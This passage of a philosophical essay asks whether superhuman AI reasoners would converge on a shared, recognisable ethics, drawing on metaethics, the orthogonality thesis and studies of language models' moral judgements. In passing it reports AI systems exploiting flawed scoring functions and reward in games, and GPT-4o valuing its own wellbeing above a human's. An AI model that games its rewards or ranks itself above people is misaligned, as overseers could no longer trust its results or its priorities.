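| Act | sparing the sixth patient | killing the sixth patient |
| Fact | killing would leave five people alive instead of one | the patient has not consented |
| Conclusion | sparing the patient is not permissible | killing the patient is not permissible |

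Both deductions are valid, so a perfect reasoner would accept both without learning which axiom to believe. Together, the axioms imply that the surgeon has no permissible option, and they lead to a contradiction only if one adds that some option must always be permissible.

A better reasoner could help resolve the many moral disputes that are partly about consequences. For instance, a utilitarian might oppose the killing too if hearing what the surgeon had done would make patients stop trusting hospitals. But the example rules out such effects, and skill at deduction does not settle the disagreement that remains.

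### Whether mathematical axioms are better off

Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, argues that it is mostly wrong to think that mathematics, unlike moral philosophy, starts from self-evident axioms. For example, under the axiom of replacement, which is part of standard set theory, if one replaces every member of a set with something else by a definable rule, the results also form a set. Few people would find this obvious, and it implies that enormous infinite sets exist. Mathematicians accept it largely because it lets them prove other things they find plausible.

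Philosophers use a similar method in ethics, called reflective equilibrium. They start with judgements about particular cases, look for principles that explain them, and revise the judgements or the principles until the two fit together.

Mathematicians also disagree about basic principles. Hermann Weyl rejected the principle, on which calculus rests, that any nonempty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Edward Nelson rejected the axiom that every whole number has a successor. Most mathematicians have no considered view about which axioms are true, but Clarke-Doane thinks disagreement is common among those who do. Nearly everyone accepts some simple claims in both subjects, such as that 1 + 1 = 2 and that it is wrong to burn babies for fun, but these claims are too weak to determine a whole theory.

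Gilbert Harman pointed to another difference, which is that scientists need mathematics to explain what they observe but don't seem to need moral principles. Clarke-Doane answers that science probably doesn't need much of standard mathematics either, including the axiom of replacement. This answer works for higher set theory, but arithmetic and calculus still have a kind of support from science that no moral principle has.

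The comparison therefore gives step 2 some support but does not help step 3. Reflective equilibrium can lead two careful reasoners to different conclusions. In the surgeon's case, one may keep the principle that we should do the most good and give up the judgement that the surgeon must not kill, while the other does the reverse. A superhuman reasoner could find consequences and contradictions we had missed and so rule out some positions. But when several consistent positions remain, its choice may depend on what it found plausible at the start. Companions-in-guilt arguments can defend moral knowledge against a sceptic without showing that all good reasoners would accept the same morality.

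### Many geometries but one decision

In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), Clarke-Doane argues that mathematics and ethics differ in another way. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point not on the line, while in hyperbolic geometry infinitely many do. Neither geometry is mistaken, because they describe different spaces. Clarke-Doane extends this view, called pluralism, to most of mathematics, though he largely exempts arithmetic. In *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, he says that people who accept the axiom of choice may be right about sets, while people who reject it are right about similar things that we might call "shmets".

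Pluralism, the view that every coherent mathematical system describes something real, helps explain how we can have mathematical knowledge. Numbers and sets don't cause anything, so it is puzzling that our beliefs about them should be reliable. But if pluralism is true, mathematicians whose beliefs are coherent are unlikely to be wrong. It also makes disagreement less troubling. Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, argues that pluralism reconciles disputes about axioms with mathematical realism in a way that isn't available for moral disputes.

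We can try the same approach here by saying that the surgeon "ought-U" to do whatever the utilitarian axiom requires and "ought-R" to do whatever the rights axiom requires. Then the surgeon ought-U to kill the patient and ought-R not to, and both statements are true. But the surgeon still has to decide whether to kill the patient, whereas a mathematician can study both geometries without choosing between them.

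Clarke-Doane calls this the New Open Question Argument, after Moore's argument that one can know every natural fact about an action and still wonder whether it is good. Clarke-Doane adds that one can know that an action is good, or that one ought to do it, and still wonder whether to do it. He concludes that practical questions require a single answer in a way that many mathematical questions don't, but that we answer them by deciding, not by discovering a fact.

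If he is right, step 3 could be true without leading to shared conduct. Two superhuman reasoners could agree on every fact about ought-U and ought-R and still act differently.

### Realist replies

One of the replies Clarke-Doane discusses is that mathematical pluralism also leaves open the practical question of which concept of set to use. He accepts this but thinks it matters less in mathematics, because the main purpose of ethics is to settle what to do, and nobody expects mathematics alone to settle that.

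A realist might also say that one kind of "ought" is special because it matches a real division in nature. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, answers with an example of Matti Eklund's. Suppose two communities use the word "tasty" for different foods, and all the foods one community calls tasty happen to contain the same chemical element. That community's word then matches a more natural division, but this doesn't give the community better taste.

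Sarah McGrath suggests that there may be no rivals to "ought", just as some philosophers think there could be no property only slightly different from consciousness. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), Clarke-Doane responds that we could still ask whether to consult moral facts when deciding. To decide to save a drowning child, one needs to know that the child is drowning and that one can help, but not that helping would be good.

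The most difficult reply for Clarke-Doane is that there is no gap, because someone who concludes that they ought, all things considered, to spare the patient has already settled what to do. Clarke-Doane answers that if "settling" is just another fact, it will have rivals too, and if it is a commitment, the realist has conceded that facts alone don't settle what to do. But a realist who denies that "ought" has rivals can also deny that "settling" has any, so the argument seems unlikely to persuade a committed realist. Eklund takes the challenge seriously but criticizes how Clarke-Doane presents it, and offers what he considers a better version in *The Normative Pluriverse*.

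The convergence argument requires only that the mathematical cases don't help the realist on this point. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would settle what to believe about the zeta function without settling what anyone should do.

### Evolution and moral knowledge

Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, raises a different problem for moral realism. Most people think we have greater obligations to our own children than to strangers, and should return kindness rather than punish it. Natural selection explains why, since creatures inclined to neglect their young or attack those who helped them would have left fewer descendants.

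Street asks how this influence relates to the moral truths that realists believe in. If there is no relation, evolution shaped our moral beliefs independently of the truth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were mostly correct. If there is a relation, the realist has to say that our ancestors survived because they could perceive moral truths. Street considers this bad science, since a creature that cares for its young will have more descendants whether or not it perceives any moral truth. She concludes that moral truths depend on our attitudes. On that view, a reasoner with very different attitudes might have a different morality without being mistaken.

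A common response to Street's argument is that if it refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, which is much harder to give up. The course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) summarizes this response.

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, David Enoch (2010) tries to explain why our moral beliefs would match moral truths that did not cause them. If survival is usually good, and natural selection favours creatures that value what helps them survive, then those creatures' moral beliefs will tend to be true. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony. His explanation of why our moral beliefs are reliable depends on a moral claim, that survival is good. This apparent circularity is not unique to ethics, since explanations of why our eyesight is reliable also depend on things we have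 learned by looking.

Even if Enoch's answer works for people, it doesn't easily extend to machines, because it relies on our ancestors having been selected for survival. A system trained to produce correct proofs has no such history, so Enoch's answer gives no reason to expect the system's moral beliefs to be true unless it learns them from us. Defending human moral knowledge this way therefore makes step 3 harder to defend for reasoners that did not evolve.

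De Lazari-Radek and Singer's account would cover machines because it bases ethics on reason rather than evolved feelings. They argue that evolution casts doubt on judgements that favour ourselves or our families, but not on impartial concern for everyone, which natural selection would not have produced. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, objects that evolution also explains why we think suffering is bad. If evolutionary explanations undermine our partiality, they undermine that belief too. We might defend the belief despite its origins, but then we may be able to defend partiality in the same way.

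Their conclusion also creates a problem for step 4. If reason leads to complete impartiality, that conclusion contradicts the widespread belief that parents owe more to their own children than to other children. The further an ethics moves from the judgements evolution gave us, the harder people may find it to recognize as their own.

### Whether moral knowledge would move a reasoner

Step 5 concerns motivation, and a reasoner could satisfy the other four steps without satisfying it. Nebel (2012) points out that Parfit himself did not think moral beliefs necessarily motivate people.

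The best-known reason to doubt step 5 is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent system could therefore have counting grains of sand or calculating digits of pi as its only final goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

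Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but it does not depend on that view. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. To show that an intelligent agent need not be fully rational, Bostrom uses Parfit's example of a person who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. This person would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers that irrational, but the person could still be excellent at planning.

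The opposing view, moral internalism, is that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung describes how the mathematician Olle Häggström combined internalism with moral realism. If there are moral truths and we can know them, a superintelligence would know them too, and if knowing them brings motivation, it would be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while about 41% were for internalism and 45% against. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the combination is less popular than these figures suggest.

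Dung's main objection is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what an intelligent system will do. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but never feel any pull to follow it. A strict internalist will say that the professor uses moral words without really judging that anything is wrong. The internalist would also deny that a superintelligence had made a sincere moral judgement if it said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but that would not stop it from doing so. Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither.

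*The Domain of Orthogonality*, a forum post, argues that Bostrom concedes too little, because a large share of the combinations of goals and intelligence would be impossible if moral truths were self-motivating. This would follow if a highly intelligent agent had to understand those truths fully. Bostrom replies that such an agent might lack whatever ability that understanding requires and still plan superbly. The dispute therefore depends on whether an agent can be skilled at planning without understanding morality.

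The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that a system with high general intelligence would usually acquire both. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible, not what is likely. Dung answers that understanding morality still isn't the same as caring about it. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips could be the best moral philosopher in the world and have no reason, by its own standards, to change that goal.

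### What theorem provers show about motivation

Systems that find mathematics on request illustrate how one skill can serve different goals. AlphaTensor found different schemes when its designers rewarded speed instead of fewer multiplications, and AlphaEvolve exploited errors in badly designed scoring functions. Dung cites similar behaviour in video games as evidence that ability and goals can vary independently in systems trained by reward.

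This is evidence for the orthogonality thesis only within narrow tasks. It is debatable whether AlphaTensor has goals, and its score measured nothing of moral importance. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real-world problems under any reward. If only systems with certain goals can learn some general abilities, the thesis might fail for the systems that matter most.

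Theorem provers provide even less evidence about internalism, the claim that sincere moral judgements motivate. A system could prove both conclusions about the surgeon without being moved to kill or spare anyone, but this would not count against internalism, because the system would only have shown what follows from each axiom without judging what the surgeon ought to do. Testing step 5 would require a system that reaches its own moral conclusions and has the opportunity to act against them.

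## Whether people could recognize an ethics found by a superhuman reasoner

Suppose a system far more capable than any person reports that keeping pets, which nearly everyone accepts, is gravely wrong, and gives a 40,000-page argument. This resembles the Riemann proof on the day of its release, when a short conclusion came with an argument too long to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in that proof a day later, because people had read the statement and several proof-checking kernels had checked the rest. The verdict on pets would need a counterpart to the people's reading of the statement and another to the kernels' check of the argument.

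| | Riemann proof | Verdict on pets |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | a few lines, which experts vetted | one sentence, but people disagree about what "wrong" means |
| Assumptions | Lean's three standard axioms | facts about animals, and moral premises |
| Steps | a kernel checked them | a kernel could check them, if they are deductions |
| Second opinion | independently written kernels | other AI systems, which learned from similar text |
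| Explanation | adds understanding to a result already certain | has to show that the verdict is true as well as why |

### What a kernel could check

The system could write its argument in Lean, and Lean's kernel could check every step. But as with the two verdicts on the surgeon, this would show only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Some premises would be factual, such as a claim about how dogs fare when their owners leave them alone all day. Others would be moral, such as the claim that nobody may create a creature that can never leave its creator.

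A certificate would be most useful if the list of premises were short. Lean can print the axioms that a theorem depends on, so people could read those and skip the 40,000 pages between them and the conclusion. The number of premises matters because small doubts add up. If a valid argument has $n$ independent premises, each with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{conclusion}) \ge p^n.$$

If a valid argument has twenty independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, its conclusion is only guaranteed to be at least about 36% likely. With a thousand premises at 99.9% each, that minimum is about 37%. If the system's argument relied on thousands of separate judgements about cases, readers would have little more than the system's word for the conclusion, even with a perfect certificate.

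Readers could also conclude that a premise is false because they reject the conclusion. Suppose someone is 99% sure that keeping pets is permissible and then learns that the argument is valid. Unless they become less sure about pets, they must think there is at most a 1% chance that all the premises are true. They can reject the argument without knowing which premise is false. Mathematicians could in principle give up an axiom in the same way, but the Riemann proof gave them little reason to, because few had been confident that the hypothesis was false.

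Defining "wrong" formally is a further problem. Experts could compare Mathlib's definition of the zeta function with what they already knew about the function, but anyone writing a formal definition of "wrong" would have to choose between something like ought-U and ought-R, and that choice is a large part of what people disagree about.

### Consistency, track records and reflective equilibrium

Researchers can already test an AI's moral judgements for consistency. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 scenarios to five models from different companies. Twenty of the scenarios formed ten pairs, each describing the same situation in different words, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs. Madur also took ten situations and varied details such as a person's race, religion or occupation. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, changed its verdict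 in three of the ten situations, but in one when it reasoned first.

Such tests catch errors, but a bad set of values can pass them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. Preferences are inconsistent if they form a cycle, as when a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle. Yet from the same kind of choices, the team calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

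A track record would be more informative. If a system had often condemned practices before people recognized they were wrong, its verdict on pets would deserve attention. Researchers could try to build such a record by training a model only on texts from before 1750 and asking it about slavery. But Quakers in Pennsylvania had petitioned against slavery in 1688, so the model might repeat an argument it had read. People today would also score its answers by their own moral beliefs, so the test would reward anticipating present opinion, which the verdict on pets contradicts.

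Medicine avoids this circularity because a biopsy can show whether a cancer-detection system was right. *Limitations of Computational Morality* similarly contrasts such systems, which developers can test for safety, with chatbots that act as moral advisers.

A superhuman reasoner could look for an ethics as many philosophers would, by reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements. If it started from human judgements, it might find that our beliefs about captivity and consent conflict with our acceptance of pets, and work out which revision would change the fewest other beliefs. People could check its work one conflict at a time, since each conflict would involve beliefs they recognize as their own. But they could still resolve a conflict differently, for example by continuing to accept pets and revising their beliefs about captivity. If the system had started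 from judgements that people don't share, its equilibrium would give them no reason to change their views.

### Whether different models agree

Agreement among AI systems seems to be the closest counterpart in ethics to checking a proof with several proof-checker kernels, but language models are much less independent of one another than the kernels are.

Mazeika and colleagues measured how similar models' preferences are. They assumed that a model's value for each outcome varies around an average $\mu$ with spread $\sigma$, so that the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

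$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If the averages differ by 1 and $\sigma^2$ is 1/2 for both outcomes, the model chooses $x$ about 84% of the time. After fitting these values to each model's choices, the team compared the models' lists. The better two models did on a standard test of knowledge, the more similar their values were.

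If good reasoners converge on moral truth, we would expect this pattern, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data caused it. Their study can't separate the two explanations because it included no capable model trained on very different data. Many of the choices, such as whether to receive a pet parrot, also concerned preferences rather than right and wrong.

Models agree on most moral verdicts too. In Madur's test, all five gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. Overall agreement was 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the other 21 scenarios, many of which philosophers already dispute, it was 0.08, partly because Madur selected them for disagreement. Five models form ten pairs, of which six agree if one model differs from the rest and four agree if two do. On these 21 scenarios, an average of 5.4 pairs agreed, so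 only one model differed in about 15 of them.

If reasoning led models to the same moral truths, switching on their reasoning modes should make them agree more. Agreement on the 21 disputed scenarios rose to 0.23, but the uncertainty range for the gain includes zero. Some gain was also likely by chance, because Madur had chosen these scenarios for their disagreement. Over all 100 scenarios, agreement rose only from 0.78 to 0.79. In all five models, reasoning changed the ethical theory the model cited for its verdict more often than it changed the verdict.

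Two judges can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short cases to three leading models and to human annotators, three per case. The models matched the human majority on 88–89% of the cases and one another on 91%. In 100 of the cases, which concerned everyday right and wrong, anyone who judged an action wrong also chose reasons from a list of ten principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The team measured the overlap between two sets of reasons with the same 0-to-1 measure used in the experiment with Euclid's *Elements*.

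| Overlap between | Items cited in proofs of Euclid's theorems | Principles chosen in everyday moral cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI and AI | 0.68 (runs of one model) | 0.69 (different models) |
| AI and human | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| human and human | not measured | 0.42 |

The two columns are probably close by coincidence, since the tasks are so different. But the moral study, unlike the Euclid experiment, also compared people with one another. Two people's reasons overlapped by only 0.42, so the models' reasons differed from people's only slightly more than people's reasons differed from each other. The models were unusual mainly in how much they resembled each other. The study had only five annotators, all from a similar Central European background. Also, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict.

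The models' reasons differed most clearly from people's when they judged an excuse. In one case, somebody says they needn't pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people addressed the question by calling the excuse irrelevant to the duty to pay. Every model instead responded to the theft and called the excuse morally wrong.

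Models' moral verdicts are also easy to push in either direction. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested how nine models responded to nudges towards or away from a benchmark's answers. On factual questions, the models yielded more readily to nudges towards the benchmark's answers, with a ratio of 1.58. On moral questions the ratio was 1.04, so the direction made almost no difference. One would expect a higher ratio if the models had a firm, independent grasp of moral truth.

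Shared training data can explain most of these findings. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models can pick up moral concepts from large amounts of text without anyone teaching them ethics directly. Human writers mostly agree about easy cases and argue about hard ones, so models that learned from them should do the same. Training data may also explain why the models' reasons are so similar. A model learns from millions of writers, so its answers may be something like an average, and two averages usually differ less than two individuals. Companies later train their models toward similar standards of helpfulness and politeness, which could add to the effect. In Machidon's study, the leading models chose respectfulness more often than people did and promise-keeping less often.

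### Familiar or alien

People would have trouble recognizing a superhuman ethics whether it looked familiar or alien. If it looked familiar, the system might have copied it from us, so its agreement with us would be weak evidence that the ethics is correct. We also couldn't easily tell whether an alien ethics was a discovery or an error.

A hypothetical example shows how hard it could be to tell a system's correct moral condemnations from its mistaken ones. Suppose it examines 1,000 accepted practices, of which ten are gravely wrong. It condemns nine of those ten and mistakenly condemns 5% of the rest, or about 50. Then only about 15% of the practices it condemns are really wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 practices are gravely wrong and the system is equally accurate, the share rises to 67%. Most people in many societies once accepted slavery, so the assumption of 100 gravely wrong practices isn't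 absurd. In mathematics, a proof assistant's kernel keeps the rate of wrongly accepted theorems close to zero. In ethics, nobody knows how common either mistaken condemnations or wrong practices are, because measuring them would require a comparable check, which ethics lacks.

A real system's ethics would probably be mostly familiar, agreeing with ours about murder and promises but not about pets. The agreement would be weak evidence that the system was right about pets, because a system that had copied our ethics would agree with us just as often. The disagreement would be more informative, since the system is less likely to have copied it from us. But a disagreement could also be an accident of training, as GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives presumably was.

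Training a system from scratch, without human moral writing, would not escape the dilemma. It would rule out copying as the reason the system arrived at an ethics like ours, but designers would need some standard of right and wrong to score its moral conclusions, and the system would then learn that standard. AlphaTensor could learn from scratch because its designers could score a scheme for multiplying matrices without already having one.

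### Whether digestion would help

An optimist could reasonably point to the mathematical cases, where specialists were able to explain the surprising unit distance and Jacobian results within days. The argument about pets might also fit in a few pages that people find compelling. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can pass on moral understanding when speaker and listener work together. If so, a system that worked patiently with us might teach us its reasons.

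This could work well for parts of the argument. Biologists could check its claims about animals, and anyone could see whether its principles condemned something they were sure was harmless. A short argument from beliefs people already hold might persuade them, as such arguments have before.

But digestion is harder in ethics. Mathematicians knew that the Jacobian counterexample was correct before Tao explained it, so his explanation only had to show why. Readers of the argument about pets would have to decide from the explanation itself whether the conclusion was true. If the argument never convinced them, they would not know whether it was too deep for them or wrong.

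They might also judge the explanation by its style. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults who didn't know the source of the moral evaluations they read rated GPT-4's above those written by people. However, undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to style.

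A later study, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), used a stronger human competitor. It took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. To try to match his style, it gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a model. Online volunteers, business students and a panel of scholars and clergy found the two sources about equally useful. When they had to choose without knowing the source, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports that a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues also found that people can see models' moral advice as comparable to, or better than, that of professional ethicists.

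Meincke and colleagues then tested how knowing the source affects people's preferences, using 642 new participants in three groups. Participants who saw only the dilemmas preferred a human adviser 72.6% of the time. Those who also read both pieces of advice preferred the human's 53.2% of the time if the advice was labeled by source, and 46.3% if it wasn't.

These ratings measure whether advice seems useful, and advice can seem useful and still be wrong. They suggest that a capable system could persuade many people to give up their pets. It could probably also write a persuasive defence of keeping them, so people would be wise to ask for both. If both arguments convinced them, that would be weak evidence for either conclusion. By contrast, a theorem prover with a sound kernel will never accept proofs of both a statement and its negation from consistent axioms.

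### Accepting a verdict without its reasons

If nobody can understand the argument, people have to decide whether to give up their pets on the system's word. Philosophers have debated a smaller version of this question as moral testimony. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, observes that it is fine to take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems odd to stop eating meat just because she says it's wrong.

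Hills accepts that trusting the friend can give someone moral knowledge, but it usually can't give them moral understanding, which for Hills consists of six abilities. Someone who understands why a verdict is true can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, and they can do both in similar cases. Someone who understood the argument about pets, rather than having only the verdict, could say whether it applied to guide dogs or aquarium fish. These abilities are close to what De Toffoli and Duede expect an intelligible proof to give mathematicians.

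Hills thinks understanding also affects how much moral credit an action deserves. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody said it was right does the right thing, but in her view the action lacks moral worth because the shopkeeper isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. Julia Markovits disagrees, comparing the shopkeeper to a patient who takes medicine on a doctor's advice. The patient seems to act rightly, and for a good reason, without knowing how the medicine works.

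*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that there is nothing generally wrong with relying on other people's moral judgement. People do it whenever they ask for moral advice. For example, a couple planning a wedding might ask a friend whether it's fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. They have good reason to ask, since their own interests may bias them. Sliwa thinks that the cases in the literature where such reliance seems strange have other explanations. A man who phones a friend to ask whether to save a drowning child when doing so would ruin his suit is disturbing because he doesn't already know the answer, not because he trusts his friend.

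The point about bias applies to pet owners, who would rather not learn that they are doing something terrible. Hills, too, accepts that people should sometimes defer if they have good reason to distrust their own judgement. So the two philosophers' disagreement matters less here than whether the system is reliable about ethics.

People who expect a superhuman reasoner to discover moral truths have a reason to defer to it. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, points out that if there are deep moral facts, as there are deep scientific ones, some people should be better at finding them. Moral realists then have to explain why deferring to those people doesn't seem as normal as deferring to a scientist. A realist who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of a certificate, but would keep a dog despite the system's verdict that doing so is wrong,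 has to explain the same difference.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that deferring in ethics seems suspicious for the same reason as deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. This would explain why people hesitate to follow a friend's moral judgment. It would justify hesitating to follow a superhuman system only if people had no good evidence that the system was better placed to judge ethics as well as mathematics.

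Such evidence is hard to get without assuming a moral theory. Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. A utilitarian might test the system on how well it compares the consequences of actions, while a defender of rights might fail it for approving of a surgeon who kills one patient to save five. Patients don't face this problem when they judge doctors, because people with very different theories of medicine can usually agree on who recovered.

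People can still defer to the system to different degrees. If they gave its verdict on pets even a 15% chance of being right, they might stop breeding dogs that struggle to breathe at once, since this would require little sacrifice and many could defend it on other grounds. Taking healthy dogs away from their owners would require much better evidence, because it would do obvious harm if the system were mistaken.
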